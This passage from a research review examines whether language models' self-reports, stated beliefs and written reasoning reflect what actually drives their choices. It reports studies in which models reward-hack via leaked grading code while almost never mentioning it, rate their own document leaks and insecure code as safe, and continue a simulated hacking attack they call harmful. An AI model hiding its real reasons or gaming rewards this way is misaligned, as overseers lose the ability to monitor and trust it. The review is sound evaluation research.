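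The size of the request's effect also fits poorly with the emotional explanation. If the request amplified an emotional process already at work, it should matter most in the models with the largest mediated effects. The order in the table is exactly the reverse, and GPT-3.5 has the smallest mediated effect and by far the largest reaction to being asked. However, four models are too few to settle this, and a model that already punishes nearly every unfair split has little room to punish more.

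To test whether the act of rating mattered, whatever the question was about, Liu and colleagues had 66 people solve two small sums and click the answers on a similar grid. These people punished about as often as they did with no question, and less often than those who rated their emotions (Cohen's d = 0.19, a small difference). The article mentions this arithmetic task in its description of the model prompts, but gives results for it only from people.

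This control was at least as necessary for models, because even a neutral question shifted the probe scores in Martorell and Bianchi's experiments. The evidence on people is mixed. Philippsen and colleagues found that people punished *less* when they could communicate their emotions to the other player.

### Emotion planted in the context

Researchers can also put the emotion into the conversation themselves. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models write a scene of about 100 words that would make them angry, anxious, sad or happy, without naming the emotion. They inserted the scene as the model's own answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?" and then started the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run,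 while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money. The score is the number of draws from the profitable decks minus the number from the losing ones.

Four models played in three set-ups, which differed in how the model kept track of earlier rounds. On average, the induced emotion made no significant difference. Anger had an effect in some combinations of model and set-up, but the effect was inconsistent. In one set-up, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b settled later.

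This null result is only weak evidence that anger had no effect. Over the first 40 rounds, anger lowered the score in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and set-up, raised it in 2 and left it unchanged in 1. The average drop was about 2 points on a scale from −40 to +40. None of the 12 differences was significant, but with 18 runs per condition, only a fairly large effect would have reached significance.

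Ho and colleagues collected valence and arousal ratings, which they describe as self-ratings. But they collected them in a separate call, where they told the model to judge the emotion expressed in the text and "not your own emotion". The ratings confirm that the scenes read as angry or sad, but they don't measure any state the model was in while it played. This experiment therefore has a treatment and an outcome but no self-report that could mediate between them.

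Rewording the question might not have solved this. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate both their own state and the user's at the same points in a conversation. The two ratings rose and fell together, with standardised associations of 0.27 to 0.38. A question about how the assistant seemed, which arguably concerns the model itself, did only slightly better, at 0.31 to 0.44. A low valence rating in the punishment game may therefore reflect how unpleasant the situation sounds more than it reflects the model's own state.

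Emotional context affects some decisions. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) covers 324 conversations in which six commercial models could endorse a premature decision. On a scale from 0 to 100, average endorsement was 18.6 after a neutral conversation and 31.5 after a distressed one. No model rated its own emotion, so the study again tests only the total effect of emotional context.

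*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) measured both a self-report and a behaviour. Text designed to provoke anxiety raised models' scores on a psychiatric anxiety questionnaire and increased racist and ageist bias on a benchmark. More anxious text led to more biased answers. These results don't show that anxiety caused the bias, because they are two separate effects of one treatment, which is the pattern a common input would produce.

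*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises a similar possibility about the ultimatum game, where induced emotions consistently affected whether models rejected unfair offers. Psychologists have studied this game so often that the training data probably contains many descriptions of how moods affect play. A model could therefore reproduce the published effect of sadness on rejection without being in anything like a sad state.

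### A relief tool that relieved nothing

A rating that reflects the state of a task should not change unless that state changes. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested this on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With each tool call, they had to rate how aversive their current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs included a tool described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" and helping with "processing strain", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

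After a model used this tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average. The drop was 0.38 in GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with, and between 1.38 and 1.52 in the others. A neutral tool for checking the system's status led to drops between 0 and 0.57. No model completed the task in any of the 200 runs, including those in the follow-up conditions.

The description of the tool mattered most. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's response neutral, the average drop was 1.29 points. Telling models to ignore such language and rate only their progress didn't remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Under the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool.

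One weakness is that the models chose when to use the relief tool. Its description told them to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have picked moments when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The neutral tool doesn't fully control for this because its description gave no such advice. Comparing whole sessions is safer because Szeider decided which runs had the relief tool. Between the early and late parts of a session, Grok's ratings rose by 2.78 points with the neutral tool and 1.26 with the relief tool. The other models' ratings also rose less with the relief tool, though the difference was small for Gemini (0.62 points, against 0.75 with the neutral tool).

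Szeider offers two interpretations, which ratings alone can't distinguish. The models may have written a number that suited the story of a reset, with no corresponding internal change. Or the description may have changed an internal state that the models then reported correctly, much as a placebo can reduce pain.

Either interpretation is a problem for mediation analysis. An experiment might test whether repeated failure makes a model give up, with the model's rating of aversiveness as the mediator. If the messages about failure also contain words like "strain" or "blocked", those words could change the rating. The path from treatment to mediator would then look strong even if failure itself had no effect on anything the rating measures.

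### Ratings given after an action

Ratings also change when the conversation implies that the model has just acted. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and leaks of confidential documents. They presented each action either in the user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own previous turn. The models tended to rate the same action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn. In some cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak had appeared in its own turn.

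The bias was strongest for bad actions. When the model rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99 percent chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. That chance fell to 92 percent when the model rated its code in the next turn and to 89 percent when it did so in the same reply. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code they had written after reading a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

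*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier abstract on this bias, describes it as an effect of models *thinking* they have taken an action. The later results complicate that description, because the bias depends on more than a statement of authorship. When Khullar and colleagues only told a model that it had written the code, average ratings moved by at most about half a point out of 10. The bias depended mainly on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was usually much weaker if another model had written the code.

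In the punishment game, DeepSeek-R1's valence ratings improved about 51 points more after punishing than people's did. Liu and colleagues compare this to the warm glow people get from helping others. But if models rate their own code more favorably once it is in the conversation, they may do the same with their own punishments, which could explain the improvement without a warm glow.

### Moving the rating to another conversation

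Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested how much it matters whether the report is in the same context as the behaviour. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards four behaviours: taking risks in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to social pressure), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They ran each model under about 54 conditions, varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt. They put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation in half the runs and in separate conversations in the other half.

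| Behaviour | Correlation of self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In people, stated intentions correlate with later behaviour at about 0.47. The sycophancy result looked similar when self-reports and behaviour came from the same conversation, but not when the researchers measured them in separate conversations. The self-reports changed little between the two settings, with a correlation of 0.59, but the questionnaire altered the behaviour it was supposed to predict, which correlated at −0.02 between settings. In Qwen 235B the correlation for behaviour was −0.96, so the conditions with the most sycophancy in one setting had the least in the other.

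Either the model's answers or the questions themselves could have caused this. Kocielnik and colleagues note that a question about a policy can act as a weak instruction to follow it. Moving the questionnaire to another conversation removes both the questions and the answers, so it can't show which of them mattered.

The models behind these averages also differed widely. With all the behaviours pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but they didn't restore the lost correlation in any model, and for honesty they reduced it from 0.53 to 0.38. Liu and colleagues also relied on personas, and the first rating was always in the model's context when it made the choice. Repeating their game with ratings from separate calls would show how much of o3-mini's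 −0.73 remains.

### Which causal structures each design can exclude

| Design | Readout | Common input | Report as cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before the choice in the same context (Liu and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rating requested or not requested (Liu and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rating and behaviour in separate conversations (Kocielnik and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
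| Text rated in a separate call (Ho and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
| Rating after the action (Khullar and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
| Relief tool (Szeider) | No decision to explain | No decision to explain | No decision to explain |

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the request changed behaviour, but this result does not rule out any of three explanations. The report may have caused the change. The request is also part of the prompt, so it could instead have strengthened an internal state that drives both rating and choice, or changed the two separately.

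In the designs that rule out the self-report as a cause of the decision, the rating was either absent from the decision's context or came too late to influence it. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, this applies only to the correlations that persist when the self-report and the decision are in separate conversations, chiefly those for honesty and implicit bias. The sycophancy correlation disappears in separate conversations, so it came from something in the shared conversation, possibly the text of the self-report. Szeider's experiment rules out a different explanation, that the rating depends only on how the task is going.

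No design in the table distinguishes readout from common input, because none of these researchers changed an internal state and then measured both the rating and the decision. They also didn't keep the emotion question in the prompt and replace only the model's ratings, which would have directly tested whether the ratings affect the decision.

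## Comparing what models say they believe with what they do

A correlation between reports and decisions collected in separate contexts shows that the two vary together, but not how closely they should match if the reported belief guides the decision. Decision theory offers a stricter standard. If a doctor's estimate of the risk of heart disease guides her diagnosis, two patients with the same estimated risk should be equally likely to be diagnosed with it, and patients with a higher estimated risk should be more likely to be diagnosed.

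Yamin and colleagues turned these two requirements into tests that need only a model's stated probabilities, its actions and the true answers. Researchers can use the tests without knowing how heavily the model weighs a missed diagnosis or a false alarm, and the tests allow for some randomness in its choices. They assume that the value of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, researchers could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model prefers whatever it did.

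### Information missing from the stated probability

The first requirement is *sufficiency*. If the stated probability sums up what the model knows about whether a patient is ill, the model's action should carry no information about the patient's true condition beyond what that probability already provides.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent probability of being ill, then diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 15 of those 50 are ill, and so are 15 of the other 50, the diagnoses add no information to the stated probability. If 25 of the diagnosed patients and 5 of the others are ill, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out.

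Yamin and colleagues tested this on four medical tasks with 200 cases each. Two tasks used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying, used cases from probability models that a paediatrics expert built. In one context, a language model stated the probability of the condition. In another, it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, a form of abstention.

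None of the 16 combinations of model and task passed. In every one, the action added statistically significant information about the patient's condition beyond the stated probability. To see how much it added, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the condition from the stated probability, then included the action and measured how much the prediction error fell.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error from adding the action (95% interval) | Average monotonicity margin |
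|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 |

The results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. For diabetes, the action reduced the error by about 30 percent with Llama 4 Scout and by less than 1 percent with the other models. For heart disease, it reduced the error by 10 to 22 percent with every model. Recalibrating the stated probabilities to better match how often patients were ill didn't restore sufficiency.

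Yamin and colleagues describe a violation as a case in which the agent must "know more than they say". Imprecise reports can cause a violation even if the model doesn't systematically leave anything out of them. If the network's estimates for two patients are 26 and 34 percent and it states 30 percent for both, its diagnoses can still reflect the difference. The report in the earlier readout example would also fail this test, because it read the right state with some noise.

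Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured one likely source of such noise. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in writing about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. When a reasoning model states a belief in one context and acts in another, it reasons separately each time and may reach different conclusions. The action can then carry information beyond the stated belief, even if both answers follow perfectly from their own reasoning. Separate contexts prevent reactivity, but they also make sufficiency harder to satisfy.

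### Whether actions follow the stated probability

The second requirement is *monotonicity*. As the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. With only two actions, this would mean the share of positive diagnoses never falls. Deferral complicates this because it can replace either diagnosis, and nobody knows how the model values it.

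Yamin and colleagues therefore fit the values to the data. They sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and give each action a score between 0 and 1 for how much it gains in value when the patient is ill. One action must score 0 and another 1. Suppose a negative diagnosis scores 0, deferral 0.5 and a positive diagnosis 1. A group with 60 percent negative diagnoses, 30 percent deferrals and 10 percent positive diagnoses has an average score of 0.25. If the next group has 30, 30 and 40 percent, its average is 0.55, a step of 0.30. The method searches for the scores that make the smallest step between neighbouring groups as large as possible. This step is the margin in the table. If it is negative, no choice of scores makes the average rise from every group to the next.

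The models did better here. The margin was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations and indistinguishable from zero in 6. The only clear violation was Llama 4 Scout's on the fever task, and it was tiny (−0.011). Llama 4 Scout did worst on sufficiency, but its average margin was higher than that of either version of GPT-5, mainly because of the crying task. So a model's actions can follow its stated probabilities in the right direction and still depend on much that those probabilities leave out.

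### Why passing is not enough

Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports a random probability and separately picks a random action. Its action reveals nothing about the patient, so it passes the sufficiency test perfectly. This is why they also need the monotonicity test. Apart from chance differences, the random agent would choose each action at the same rate whatever probability it reported, so its margin would be zero. A zero margin doesn't count as moving in the wrong direction, but only a positive margin shows that actions change with the stated belief.

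The researchers also prove that if a model passes both tests, some nearly rational agent that really held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. Other kinds of agent could have produced it too, and they point out that these include one that misreports its beliefs cleverly enough.

A model with the common-input structure could also pass these tests. If the network calculated a patient's risk the same way for the report and the diagnosis, the diagnosis would contain no information beyond the stated probability, and the two would rise together. The tests can show that a stated probability is a poor summary of what guides the action, but they can't show that the action depends on whatever produced the report.

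A model's stated beliefs can also match its actions but contradict one another. For example, the stated risk for a patient of unknown age should equal the average of the stated risks for older and younger patients, weighted by the stated chance of each age group. Models typically broke such rules far more than a conventional statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the action tests were not necessarily better at following them.

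### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief from many answers rather than from one stated probability. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 separate prompts, three to ask in different ways how likely something was and 13 to ask for a yes-or-no decision that depended on it.

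Their statistical model assigns each case a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the inferred belief. For each decision, the log-odds of answering yes are α + β × (log-odds of *z*), where β is positive. They inferred *z* from the answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict those answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Allowing two inferred numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

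For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers, which helps researchers who can only ask one question. The share was much lower for weaker models.

The decision prompts included sets of three that should lead to the same choice. One version told the model to act if the probability was above 20 percent. Another offered a bet that won 4 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. If *p* is the probability of the event, the expected gain is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 20 percent. The third penalized a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm, which implies the same threshold. Smolin and Wilder could then estimate the value of *z* at which a model was equally likely to answer yes or no, and compare it with the instructed threshold.

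Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent versions and often needed a higher probability before betting. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds are shown, came closest to following the instructions, and its thresholds were largely the same across versions.

A mismatch between a stated probability and an action therefore doesn't always mean the two come from different beliefs. If a model states 30 percent and declines the bet, it has broken the rule in the prompt. But if it reliably accepts the same bet whenever its belief is above 40 percent, the belief still predicts its choices, and the error is in how the model turns a belief into an action. Smolin and Wilder present their results only as evidence about prediction. A single number could predict all 16 answers even if the network computed each one separately from the same description of the case.

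### Correct reports and bad moves

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze drawn in text, where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The maze was always in full view, and the researchers knew the best move at every step.

The gap in their title is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action, given its beliefs and preferences. They estimated the beliefs with probes on the network's activations, not from verbal reports, and inferred the preferences from the model's choices. The average gap fell from 0.467 before written reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the probes recovered the agent's position less accurately after reasoning. The estimate depends heavily on the inferred preferences, which predicted only 29 percent of new actions before reasoning and 45 percent after,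 compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred preferences.

In a separate analysis of verbal reports, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to find out which move it favoured and, in different passes, asked it about the current state of the maze. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved into the wall anyway. They also examined 682 points at which the favoured move changed, and found that at least one of the six reports they tracked switched between right and wrong at only 14 of them.

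This shows that the model rarely changed its mind because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings. Other beliefs may still have mattered. A model can read the position of a wall straight from the prompt, but choosing a move also means working out a route, and the six reports didn't cover routes. Adding the reports to a statistical model did somewhat improve its predictions of when the favoured move would soon change for the worse.

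*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports simulated replays of a hacking incident. Six of the seven models often continued an attack that they said, when asked separately, would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the target was real.

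### The stated reason and the best predictor

People who ask a model about a decision often want the reason for it, not a probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the reason a model gives with the one its other choices suggest. Four models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, chose between two options that differed on four attributes. When the options were drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. In a single output, the model chose an option and then named the attribute that had mattered most. Because the stated reason came after the choice, it could not have caused the choice.

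For each model and setting, a logistic regression fitted to the choices in 400 problems gave every attribute a weight. On 100 new problems, each attribute's contribution was its weight times the difference between the two options on that attribute. The attribute that contributed most towards the predicted choice was the inferred driver. The regressions correctly predicted 80.4 percent of the new choices, and the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver in 61.0 percent of cases.

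Some of the disagreement is harmless, because when two attributes contribute almost equally, naming either is reasonable. In the quarter of cases where the top attribute led by the least, the model named a different attribute from the inferred one 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent in the quarter where it led by the most. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the choice the model actually made. The regression is also an imperfect standard, since it gets about one choice in five wrong.

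They also tested the two candidate reasons by changing the prompt. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the inferred driver differed, removing the inferred driver from the descriptions changed the choice 59 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the named attribute. This is better evidence than the match rate because it comes from an intervention, and it favours the regression over the model's own account. But the named attribute may still have mattered. To judge that, we would need to compare the 36 percent with how often removing one of the other attributes changes the choice.

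When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border, models named it in at most 0.3 percent of cases. Common sense would produce the same result, so this isn't evidence that the models had access to their own decision process. In three of the four models, extended reasoning brought the attribute they named closer to the one inferred to drive their decisions. It had the opposite effect in the fourth, Ministral 3 14B, but the reasoning version of that model was trained separately.

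### Self-descriptions across 25 models

The gap between self-report and behaviour is wider when models report on their general tendencies. Earlier studies mostly used personality questionnaires written for people, so their poor results might only show that human traits don't suit language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits.

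Contreras also collected 2,500 replies from these models to ordinary requests. Human raters scored 300 of them for the same five traits, and three language models scored all 2,500.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
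| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The human ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so unreliable ratings can't explain the low figures in the first column. Guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse, had the most reliable human ratings, yet self-reports of it were useless. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Self-reports of verbosity did best, although with so few models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and even these hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

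On responsiveness, the language-model judges agreed with the models' self-reports much more than people did, even after Contreras controlled for length and formatting. A researcher who relied on the judges alone would have thought the self-reports fairly accurate.

These correlations are across models, so they don't show whether one model's rating before a decision tracks that decision. Kocielnik and colleagues compared conditions within each model and asked about the specific behaviour they then tested. They found a clear correlation for honesty, even when the self-report and the test were in separate conversations. A model's general description of itself is probably a much worse guide to a decision than its answer to a question about that decision.

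### Models that describe what they learned

Some of the best evidence for accurate self-reports comes from models in which researchers created a preference. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples of choices between a risky and a safe option. The examples never labelled an option as risky. Models that had learned to take the risky option nevertheless described themselves as risk-seeking when asked.

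The models couldn't have copied this description from the training examples or from choices in the same conversation. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training could have produced the choices and the description separately. Training would then be a common cause of both, and the model could describe its preference without detecting it.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what the training had changed. In Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning a single layer on the risk examples mostly added the same vector to the activations, even on unrelated text such as a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained one vector directly on the choices, without any self-descriptions. Adding this vector to the original model was as effective as fine-tuning at producing the matching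 self-description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this approach to two other trained behaviours, including writing insecure code.

One internal change can therefore produce both the choice and the report, as in a readout. Lindsey takes the result as a sign that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from introspection. Another possible explanation is that the vector represents risk or caution in general and makes related words more likely in any context. For one vector from a model trained to choose safely, the most strongly promoted words included "cautious" and "lowering". If this explanation is right, the vector should also change how the model describes other people's attitudes to risk. Other researchers have begun to steer risk-taking and measure both choices and reports, as in *Representational Control over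 Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026).

Plunkett and colleagues set a harder task, for which a general idea such as risk would not be enough. They created 100 decision-makers and gave each one random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat, and one attribute was ceiling height. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights. They then estimated the weights each model used from 50 new choices per character. In separate contexts, they asked each model to imagine making such a decision and report only how heavily it weighed each attribute.

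The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that the paper cites as the best result in people.

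A common cause is possible here too. Fine-tuning might have stored something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model could use both to choose on Macbeth's behalf and to answer questions about him. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models introspect, and that training on choices may also have disposed the models to report the weights accurately.

Practice at reporting also improved accuracy for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. These decisions are closer to the ones that mediation studies try to explain, but the preference weights were no longer random. A model can infer from information about Jean Valjean which cereal he would choose and, separately, how much he would care about the price. The training may only have made it better at expressing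 such inferences in numbers.

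## Planting a known influence and checking whether the model names it

When a model's stated reason disagrees with a regression fitted to its choices, as in Freedman and Toni's experiments, either could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a cause to the prompt themselves. They ask the same question with and without a *cue* that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B when the cue is added, they check whether its explanation or written reasoning mentions the professor. The *mention rate* is the share of these switches in which the model mentions the cue.

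### The same test on people

For *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out identical pairs of stockings in a row and asked shoppers to pick the best. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and gave fabric quality as their reason. When the researchers asked about position, the shoppers denied that it had mattered.

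In another experiment, certain words made people more likely to give certain answers. Nisbett and Wilson asked outside observers to guess which words would have this effect. The observers guessed badly, but their guesses closely matched those of the people whose answers had changed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories of cause and effect, which a stranger could apply just as well. These explanations have the common-input structure because they depend on the situation and not on the process behind the choice.

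Critics questioned how much this proved. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the effects were visible only in comparisons between groups, while each person saw one arrangement and couldn't know what they would have chosen in another. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people report accurately on what they are attending to, but go wrong when asked later about influences they never noticed. Newell and Shanks (2014) doubted that position itself was the cause. If shoppers compare quality from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse, they will end up choosing one on the right, and citing quality would be a true but incomplete explanation of their choice.

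Smith and Miller's objection applies to language models too. The researcher sees both versions of the prompt, but the model receives only one at a time and has no record of what it would have answered without the cue. It can still mention that the professor favoured B, and most of these experiments require only that.

### The first experiments on language models

Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied the design to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. The models' explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

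*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this result as rejecting the simple causal chain from question to written reasoning to answer. If the answer changes while the reasoning stays roughly the same, the cue must affect the answer some other way. But a cue may change the reasoning without being mentioned in it, so a low mention rate alone can't show that the cue bypassed the reasoning.

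Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six cues:

- a user's remark that the answer is probably X
- an earlier turn in which the model had supposedly answered X
- a black square beside the correct option in the examples and beside X in the question
- metadata that listed X as the answer
- leaked grading code that accepted only X
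- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the answer was X

When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also examined reinforcement learning that rewarded models only for the outcome. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that this training modestly increased how often models mentioned a cue before the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit a cue for reward, they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. A cue can therefore strongly influence a model's answers and hardly ever appear in its reasoning.

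### Mention rates in 2026

Young tested similar cues on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and found 10,276 cases in which a text cue had changed the answer. For one measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. For the other, Young counted any matching keyword as a mention of the cue and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
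|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the Sonnet measure, rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained little of the difference. The professor's opinion had the highest rate on one measure and the second lowest on the other. Nearly every model that followed the professor mentioned him somewhere, but the judge often found that the mention didn't credit him with the answer.

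DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice the figure in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that more explicit cues, changes to the model and a more lenient judge could explain this. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the choice of judge made a large difference. R1 looked far more faithful than in the original study when Claude Opus 4.8 judged its reasoning, but the rate was close to the original figure when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same text.

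One disagreement between these judges shows why the rate is hard to measure. A medical question was about what to do when a competent patient refuses insulin, and leaked grading code showed that the accepted answer was to seek a legal guardian. R1 repeatedly concluded that the doctors should respect her refusal. It noted the answer in the code, wrote that it shouldn't rely on the code, returned to the code several times and finally answered that the doctors should seek a guardian. Opus 4.8 counted this as relying on the cue, but Claude 3 Opus did not. R1's visible answer defended guardianship on ethical and legal grounds and never mentioned the code.

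In the Redwood replication, all thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed planted cues. Anthropic had stated in documents released with its models that recent ones no longer did so often enough for the test to work. Claude models did follow wrong cues less than in 2025. The open-weight reasoning models were the most likely to name the cues they followed. GPT-5.6 models rarely named them, although they followed wrong cues more than most models did. However, OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic show only a summary of the reasoning, which could have left out a mention of the cue.

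All thirty models were also more likely to credit a wrong cue than a correct one, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a model that sees a correct cue can also find a good argument for the answer, and sometimes would have answered correctly on a second attempt anyway. Leaving out questions that a model ever solved without help reduced the gap to 19 points. Since advice in real prompts is often correct, tests with wrong cues probably overstate how often models acknowledge it.

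The rate also depends on which text the researcher reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a keyword search of 10,506 cases found the cue in both the reasoning and the visible answer in 32.4 percent, only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B followed a cue 819 times and never mentioned one in its visible answer. The keywords included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", so some of these mentions may be accidental. Even so, a researcher who read only the visible answers would miss most of the mentions.

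Multiple-choice cues are also much less subtle than most influences on a model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's leanings, such as whether they were liberal or conservative, and asked for advice on matters like a county vote on resettling refugees. Some prompts stated the preference outright, while others only implied it through emails or a browsing history. The information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, as it would when an agent searches an inbox.

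Among answers that matched the preference, every model was less likely to state a decision to tailor its answer when the preference was implied rather than explicit, and when it came from a tool rather than a user message. The gap between user message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute all information to its source reduced the difference in unacknowledged tailoring between tools and user messages in seven models and increased it in four. In four of those seven, the difference shrank mainly because unacknowledged tailoring became more common for user messages.

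These rates need some caution, because an answer that matches a preference may not result from it. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but in another run without the cue, it might still have taken the same side by chance.

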